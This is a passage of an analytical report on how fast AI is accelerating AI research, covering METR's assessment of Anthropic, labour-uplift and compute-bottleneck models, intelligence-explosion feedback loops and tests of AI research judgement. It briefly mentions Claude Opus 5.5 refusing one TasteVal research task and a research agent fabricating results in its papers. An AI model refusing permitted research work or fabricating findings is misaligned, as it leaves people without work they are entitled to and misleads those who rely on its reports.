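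His result depends more on the share of time spent coding than on how well code substitutes for other work. He fixes that share at 50% for simplicity and says a fuller analysis should vary it. With a 30% share, an eightfold rise in code gives 1.9x even if every line is as valuable as before. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers divided their time before and after they had agents.

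### The range that the evidence supports

An uplift of about 1.1x to 1.5x at ordinary firms by spring 2026 fits most of the evidence. METR's trial results are probably too low, and Microsoft's 24% leaves out the effect of earlier AI tools. Developers at the company with the doubling target reached 1.5x under unusually good conditions, and that figure doesn't subtract the extra work for reviewers. A few firms with new codebases and heavy use may be at 2x. Models have improved a lot since then, but the developers Hua followed had not merged noticeably more changes as a result.

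A reasonable range for the uplift from AI at AI laboratories in the middle of 2026 is 1.5x to 3x. Greenblatt's guess and Rush's more sceptical reading of the code figures are near the bottom, and Kwa's estimate is in the upper half. The laboratories have had several stronger models since, so their uplift is probably higher now. The public evidence doesn't support reading the 12x figure as twelve times as much valuable work.

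These ranges are for an engineer's whole job. The uplift-based forecasts of an Automated Coder start from the speed-up on coding alone, which is larger and, on Kwa's assumptions, could be anywhere from about 5x to 23x. Much of the extra code could be low-value, but a forecaster who used a whole-job figure instead would predict too late a date.

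## How much AI is speeding up AI research

Engineers who work twice as fast don't necessarily give their company better models twice as fast, because experiments still take time and many ideas fail. Measuring the effect on AI research as a whole means tracking how quickly a company's models improve, comparing that with an earlier period and working out what caused the difference. METR did this at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and concluded that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI was now the main reason. These findings led the AI Futures Project to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027.

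### What METR measured at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the team worked from Anthropic's records of the unreleased models and didn't try them out itself.

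The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees got access to them. It then compared the rate at which scores have risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. The internal models make that interpretation harder to defend.

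The 1.9x is less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4x. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9x is an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison is misleading and 1.9x may still be right.

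METR had evidence besides the AECI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR said that a speedup of 1.3x or 3x wouldn't have surprised it, and that the link between these tasks and broader abilities was uncertain.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI was mostly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions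 to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

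The AECI chart gives the public some evidence that Anthropic has accelerated, and outsiders can draw other trend lines through it and argue about the 1.9x. They have to take METR's word about the cause, because its reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI are redacted. Its analysis of several bottlenecks that might slow progress over the next year is redacted too. Those two judgements matter more to a forecast than the 1.9x does. If the speed-up came from hiring or from one good change in training methods, for example, it gives little reason to expect a further speed-up.

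Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the published one. That's plausible, since METR formed its judgement after seeing everything. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure about it, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

METR disclosed that one of its team members had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

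### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. Based on the public version, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

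In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). According to Brinsa, the private version of the same risk report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a speed-up of more than 2x plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

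METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic's February report overlooked the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

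A threshold of exactly 2x is hard to apply when reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x. The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy uses the fastest earlier rate that Anthropic sustained, and if that was faster than the rate in METR's baseline period, the ratio under the policy is lower than METR's.

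### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Doubling Anthropic's overall pace takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

Cotra starts from effective compute, in which computing power for training and gains from better methods multiply, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. Doubling the pace requires four units. Growth in computing power hasn't sped up, so it still contributes one unit, and better methods have to contribute three, three times as much as before. If better methods used to contribute two units out of three, they now have to contribute five out of six, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra's estimate is also 2.5–3x, which she widens to 2–3x because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

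Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers, and experiments use computing power too. Cotra assumes that research labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important:

rate of software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments follows its old trend, tripling the rate of software progress takes nine times the labour. The 2–3x range for software progress therefore corresponds to a 4–9x range for labour.

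Cotra's third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift needed after several months might be about 10x, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

| Step | Main assumption | Speed-up needed |
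|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate is right, and AI is the main cause | 2x |
| Better methods | Computing power for training grows at its old rate | 2–3x |
| Research labour at first | Labour and experiments matter equally, and experiments get no extra computing power | 4–9x |
| Research labour now | Several months of faster progress have used up easier ideas | About 10x |

A tenfold uplift here means researchers doing everything ten times as fast. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved that speedup however many people it hired. She notes that the tenfold figure is close to the roughly 12x that staff reported in October, but those reports came from informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

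The result depends heavily on the second step. Raising labour's exponent in the formula from 0.5 to 0.55 changes the estimate from 4–9x to 3.5–7.4x. If labour matters much less than experiments do, with an exponent of 0.3, the estimate is 10–39x. An estimate near 39x would be a reason to doubt that AI caused the acceleration at all.

The size of the acceleration matters just as much. METR found an acceleration of 1.4x when it included all developers. If software contributes between half and two thirds of progress, the first two steps then give a labour uplift of only about 2.6–3.2x. This is close to the top of the 1.5–3x range that the evidence on engineers' uplift supports for AI laboratories in mid-2026. In April, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even 4x. To reach 10x by October, uplift would have had to more than triple within a few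 months. This isn't impossible, because better models arrived in that time, but the 1.4x figure fits the other evidence more easily.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, proposes a different cause. Progress at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when companies began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. Almost all of that speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled. If each company had one such speed-up at a different time, Anthropic's may be a delayed gain from reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

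OpenAI's figures show that reinforcement learning can have an effect this large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting unseen text, the skill that a model learns in pre-training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the ECI and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The ECI usually rises by roughly 15 points a year, so the 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress.

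METR's account is partly compatible with this one. METR says that factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, and that a slow period at Anthropic beforehand could make the change look larger than it was. The two accounts disagree about why progress stayed fast in 2026. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, so in its view the cause changed while the pace stayed high.

The AECI trend can't show whether that happened. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should follow a steady, steeper line after the break, as OpenAI's did. But AI that helps more each month could produce the same line if ideas also get harder to find, as Cotra assumes. To distinguish the two explanations, outsiders would need to know which improvements raised the scores and how much AI contributed to each. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that may be relevant, but Anthropic redacted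 them.

### More computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this input probably grew faster because of AI. If researchers can write and test ideas more quickly, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments.

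He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45. If AI triples the effective labour and computing power stays the same, software progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If Anthropic also triples the computing power for experiments, progress becomes three times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If the two together explain the 80% that METR attributes to AI, labour accounts for about 44% of the whole acceleration. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half and says that this doesn't depend on the exact formula. If overall progress doubled, AI's own contribution would then be less than 1.5x, compared with the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues used in their forecast.

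He infers what Anthropic probably did from its incentives, which doesn't establish how much computing power researchers received. Anthropic also needs chips to train its main models and serve customers, so it might not have been able to triple the supply for experiments. If that supply had grown only 1.7 times for a threefold rise in labour, the same calculation would put AI's share at about 57%.

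Better AI and extra computing power need separate treatment in a forecast, even if AI deserves some credit for the extra computing power because the company would have had less use for it otherwise. A better model can help more researchers at once, whereas more experiments require chips that someone has to buy or divert from another use. An acceleration that needs both can slow down when growth in the supply of chips does. For the same reason, Tadepalli thinks his result favours regulation that restricts computing power for research.

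### Whether the index exaggerates the change

A doubling on a capabilities index is harder to interpret than a doubling of speed in miles per hour. The distance between two scores depends on the statistical model's estimate of each benchmark's difficulty, and 15 points at the top of the scale may not represent the same gain in ability as 15 points lower down. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so the assumptions about difficulty matter more for recent scores than for older ones. These problems are a good reason to take METR's 1.1–2.9x range more seriously than the narrower interval around 1.9x.

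*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic might also optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the AECI relative to Epoch AI's independent tests. METR considered nearly the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes for benchmarks less than others do. Neither would explain an acceleration unless the degree of tuning changed around October 2025.

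The same analysis suggests that Mythos Preview may have used more compute than the trend predicts, because it belongs to a new tier of larger models. If so, progress could slow again as later models return to the trend. METR's finding about training compute counts against this, and so do the later internal models, which made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

A jump and a lasting change could both have happened. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fit the data quite well. Under Cotra's first two steps, 1.63x would require a labour uplift of about 4–5x. dprkay also noted that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and took them to be versions of the same underlying models. If so, the chart contains less independent evidence than its number of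 points suggests.

### What OpenAI's data add

If AI is nearly doubling the pace at Anthropic, it should be having a similar effect at OpenAI, whose coding agents are roughly as capable. OpenAI has published two relevant sets of data, and they seem to conflict.

One measure of AI progress is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

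This could be a sign of AI-driven research, but it also has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems, applied the improvements its researchers had saved up, and used computing power that had been available for some time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around the start of the acceleration as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly observes that pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts.

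The ECI and METR's index, the MCI, show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use extra output. A capabilities index usually tests a model that can write out its reasoning before answering, while loss measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text. A company can therefore improve one without improving the other at the same rate. METR calls this a hypothesis, and it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but pointed out that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

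OpenAI's figures on its researchers' work are harder to reconcile with METR's conclusion. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) notes that researchers' use of coding agents had risen about tenfold since July and that code per contributor had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI were greatly speeding up the search for better methods, one would expect more experiments, as the Anthropic researcher described to METR. The experiments might instead have become larger or better chosen, which a count wouldn't show. But one would also expect the count to level off if researchers had too few chips to test all the code they were producing.

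### The feedback loop and where computing power could limit it

Whether acceleration leads to further acceleration is a separate question from how close AI is to automating research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The loop accelerates without extra chips only if the three stages together are strong enough, so a weak stage can cancel the effect of a strong one.

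METR's report mainly informs his view of how much labour a more capable AI provides. If the report is right, about two years' worth of progress on the index produced far more additional research labour than he had expected. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he previously thought. This conclusion depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration, which nostalgebraist and Tadepalli dispute.

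He has also become a little more optimistic about how much capability a given research effort produces, because some of the recent acceleration seems to have come from progress getting easier. Doubts about AI's role support this change. Someone who thinks AI contributed little labour, but accepts that progress sped up, should conclude that research effort goes further than expected, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also grew faster. Tadepalli thinks the computing power did, so on his view the report is weaker evidence about either stage.

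Davidson learned least about how far additional labour can raise total research effort when computing power is limited. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in computing power for training, which counts against the extreme view that additional labour barely helps. But he finds a more moderate view plausible, in which limited computing power caps research at several times today's pace. Two simple formulas show why current data can't test that view. In one, software progress rises with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, and has no upper limit. In the other, it follows Amdahl's law. A fifth of the process is waiting for experiments, which extra labour can't shorten, so progress can never exceed five times its original pace.

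| Research labour | Software progress with no limit | Software progress with a limit of 5x |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2x | 2.5x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 3.6x |
| 100x | 10x | 4.8x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 5x |

The two formulas give nearly the same result for the uplifts claimed so far, though the one with a limit predicts slightly faster progress. They diverge only when AI provides roughly a hundred times as much labour as the human staff did, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on their results in that range.

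Computing power could also limit progress because some methods only work, or can only be shown to be useful, in very large training runs. If much of the progress in algorithms comes from such methods, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would run out of discoveries they could make with those chips. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, which Davidson considers slight evidence against this limit. But METR wasn't confident in that assessment, and a year is too short to reveal a limit that appears only after research has become several times faster.

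Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but could still "go either way". He is less convinced than the AI Futures Project that one will happen. He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if the feedback loop were too weak to keep it accelerating.

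## Which abilities are expected after coding, and why

Even if AI automates coding, a company must still wait for people to choose projects, interpret ambiguous results and deal with the physical world. Anyone who expects Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) soon after automated coding must also expect AI to learn to do those tasks quickly. The reasons AI got good at coding and mathematics before other skills suggest which abilities will come next.

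### Why code and mathematics came first

Programmers have published vast amounts of code, much of it with tests, bug reports and a record of every change, and mathematicians have published proofs and contest problems with known answers. Few managers have published what they tried, why, and how it turned out.

Programs can grade code and mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this suits reinforcement learning well, though such grades measure quality narrowly and leave out things like tone and helpfulness.

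Automatic marking is fast as well as cheap. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. If each attempt takes one minute to test, 1,000 machines can mark all 16,000 attempts in 16 minutes. If an expert who charges $100 an hour needs half an hour per attempt, the marking takes 8,000 hours and costs $800,000. Some work can't be marked until its results appear months or years later, and spending more money doesn't shorten the wait.

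People also disagree about what is good. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals. Before discussing them, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 53% of the time. In a simple model where every pair has a right answer and judges make independent mistakes, a developer needs about 1 / (2a − 1) times as many judgments as it would need from a perfect judge, where a is the probability that two judges agree. That is about 17 times as many at 53% agreement and just under twice as many at 77%, which *TASTE* reached by adding a discussion and dropping unclear pairs. Collecting more judgments doesn't help if all the judges share the same bias.

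Finally, AI developers want models that write better code for their own use. Their staff can judge the code and use it the same day, and the developers also earn money by selling coding agents.

If these advantages explain the order so far, AI research should come soon after coding, because a small training run gives a numerical score within hours. Office work should take longer, since people have to judge much of it and companies keep most of the records private. Laboratory science requires slow experiments, and learning on the job depends on feedback that can take months. Physical work is often easy to check, since anyone can see whether a robot has folded a shirt, but each attempt takes time on real equipment, and there is much less recorded movement than text to learn from.

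### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

The delays could be short if training on code and mathematics also improves everything else. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by training small models on mathematics alone, and found that the effect depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers raised a model's score on a coding benchmark from 30% to 41%, and its average on tests of conversation, common sense and following instructions from 46% to 53%. When the same model instead learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, that average fell below 30%.

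In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared automatic marking with a reward model, a second AI that predicts which answers people would prefer. They trained one copy of a small model on 5,000 mathematics problems with automatic marking, and another on 5,000 open-ended requests with the reward model.

| Benchmark | Before training | After mathematics with automatic marking | After open-ended requests with a reward model |
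|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 72% | 80% | 79% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 59% | 83% | 82% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4% | 30% | 61% |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 27% | 64% | 79% |

Mathematics training therefore improved conversation 45% to 71% as much as direct training did. Adding more checkable questions didn't close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many scored about the same in conversation. But the last column shows that developers can train models on work that no program can check, as long as they can predict well enough what people want. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, and an AI judged the conversations, so neither is strong evidence of how models would perform in a job.

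METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons in software and other domains. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were about 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On tests where a model operates a computer by viewing the screen or a web page, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. If horizons double every four months, a 50-fold gap is a lag of just under two years. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

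METR calls each estimate noisy because, for several benchmarks, it had only an overall score and had to assume how quickly success falls with task length. The results also only partly fit the explanation. METR notes that nearly all benchmark tasks are cheap to run and score, including those that involve operating a computer, so cheap checking evidently wasn't enough for strong performance on computer-use tasks. On one of the benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined.

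Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 models on tasks from ordinary jobs instead of benchmarks. They drew more than 6,000 written tasks from a US government database of occupations and asked people with experience of the work whether a manager would accept each response without edits. The models' success hardly depended on how long a task takes a person. For tasks ten times as long, the success rate dropped from 60% to about 53%. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the same increase in length lowers it from 60% to about 27%.

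This makes time horizons in the two fields hard to compare. Taken literally, Mertens and colleagues' curve for all their models together gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, when the best models at the time managed less than four hours on METR's software tasks. The flat curve also explains why Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of only 2.7 months. Success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose only from 60% to 70% in roughly 15 months, but on a nearly flat curve even a small rise in success lengthens the horizon a lot. The failure rate, which halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, is easier to interpret.

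The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that four more years of present trends would probably make it superhuman at many of them. METR's results fit his account well for computer use but not for driving. Todd accepts that research judgement, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

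### How fast a checkable field can move

Mathematics has nearly every advantage that code has. Once a proof is written in a formal language, a program can check each step, so a model can train without waiting for people to check its work. Mathematics is therefore a good test of how quickly AI can advance in favourable conditions.

In little more than a year, AI went from matching the best schoolchildren at mathematics to solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve. In 2025 the best models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for schoolchildren. In June 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that the startup Physical Superintelligence had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The conjecture, about when quantum computers can be exponentially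 faster than ordinary ones, had been open since 2008. That autumn an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem.

That is faster than expected from METR's trend. Suppose the horizon in contest mathematics was 100 minutes in March 2025 and doubled every three months. By October 2026 it would have reached about 130 hours, or a little over three weeks of work, but mathematicians had spent far longer on these problems. Either progress sped up or human time is a poor measure of difficulty here. The second explanation is plausible, because a problem can stay open for decades until someone has an idea that takes little time to write down.

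The proofs show that AI can go beyond human experts soon after it reaches their level. But people had already stated all these problems precisely, and AI could fail at many others without anyone hearing of it. AI should progress more slowly in fields where feedback is slower or less reliable than it is in mathematics.

### Research judgement

If the explanation is right, research judgement should come next, at least within AI research. Patel expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The AI Futures Project forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, which would have to match those researchers in judgement.

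The most careful test so far is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). It has eight open-ended tasks, in areas such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested acts only as the researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The researcher continues designing experiments until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. Because the coding agent is always the same, a model can't score better just by being a better programmer.

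Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to match the score the expert reached in 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the tasks, so its result comes from the other seven. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

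The quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing power it took, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Recent models have mainly become quicker at reaching a good score, and their advantage at the end of the 40 hours has grown much less. That speed is still valuable to a company with limited chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement improves as fast in real AI research as on their tasks.

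That assumption is doubtful, because every task comes with a fast and accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score available. But real researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress.

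Models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions from models and found no ideas that were new to the literature, but they found none in the experts' submissions either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to develop a new idea.

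TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, and models do worse on tests that include it. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a published paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's research designs won 9% of the time. According to DoNews (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's won 93%. But on the importance of the question, no OpenAI model won even half of its comparisons, and only Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder.

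Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, which may make his designs easier to beat. The result on questions is also uncertain because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is even a meaningful target. If it isn't, neither training for it nor testing it can achieve much.

The models still trail experts where the experts agree. On the pairs of safety proposals where Baig and colleagues estimated 77% agreement among researchers, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Most other models scored close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

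In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did far worse on concrete approaches. This seems to contradict Hall and Myers, who found models better at designs than at questions. But IdeaTaste scores proposals by their resemblance to what people went on to do, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued gets no credit.

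Judgement also includes day-to-day decisions. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' work where someone had taken a detour, and asked models to suggest a next step based on the session up to that point. Another Claude model then judged whether the AI's step or the person's was better. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64%. This shows improvement within five months, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong.

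### Projects that last for weeks

Recent models can finish some checkable tasks that take a person about a working week, as measured by time horizon. Anthropic expects that AI could do tasks lasting several weeks in 2027, which is consistent with projections from METR's data.

Projects without an automatic score have gone much worse. Nature Portfolio's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes a test of this by Sayash Kapoor and his colleagues, which they call a shadow evaluation. They took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days and $3,000 of computing credit per question to do the research and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

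The agent ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a respectable literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. But the authors gave its papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. It settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. It also left much of its time and computing power unused, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. Kapoor thinks fully automating open-ended research is still a long way off. Other researchers told *Nature* that tighter supporting software could fix some of the problems.

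In an experiment at Anthropic, by contrast, a team of Claude agents did better than two human researchers when both studied whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000, though their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

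Both projects required many experiments over days. The agents at Anthropic had a numerical score to improve, while Kapoor's agent had to judge for itself whether its paper was good. The two cases differ in other ways, but they suggest that a lack of feedback is a bigger obstacle than the length of a task.

Reports of AI completing very long projects need careful reading because many of these projects consist of separate pieces. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Much of it may have consisted of many short repairs. In a project where each decision depends on earlier ones, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Bengio and colleagues write that AI still struggles to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

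### General office work on a computer

Office workers move between spreadsheets, email and internal company websites, often to finish a task that nobody has fully specified. In June 2025, Patel estimated a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices.

Operating the programs was still a serious obstacle for AI systems in 2025. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* describes OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take a person about 112 seconds. People completed around 73% of the tasks, and the best AI systems in 2025 completed a little over 40%. If METR's trend held, a time horizon of two minutes in March 2025, doubling every four months, would have reached about an hour by November 2026. This projection is based on noisy data and covers only the ability to operate a computer.

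Mertens and colleagues project that by 2030 the best models will complete 88–97% of the written tasks in their study well enough for a manager to accept, and will outperform an average employee on 78–91%. They regard these figures as an upper bound because they assume that progress won't slow down.

A 97% success rate on such tasks wouldn't mean AI could do 97% of the jobs, because Mertens and colleagues included only tasks where GPT-4 had estimated a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Each task also came as a written request with the necessary information, while an employee often has to find out what needs to be done. AI does worse on whole projects. In the Center for AI Safety's test on real freelance work, AI matched a paid professional on about 16% of projects by July 2026. In November, no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

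If success at office work depends as little on task length as the flat curve suggests, AI will probably improve at short and long tasks together, without suddenly going from failing at a kind of work to doing all of it. Workers would have more warning than if each new model mastered a whole new range of tasks, but fewer tasks would remain beyond AI's abilities.

### Learning on the job

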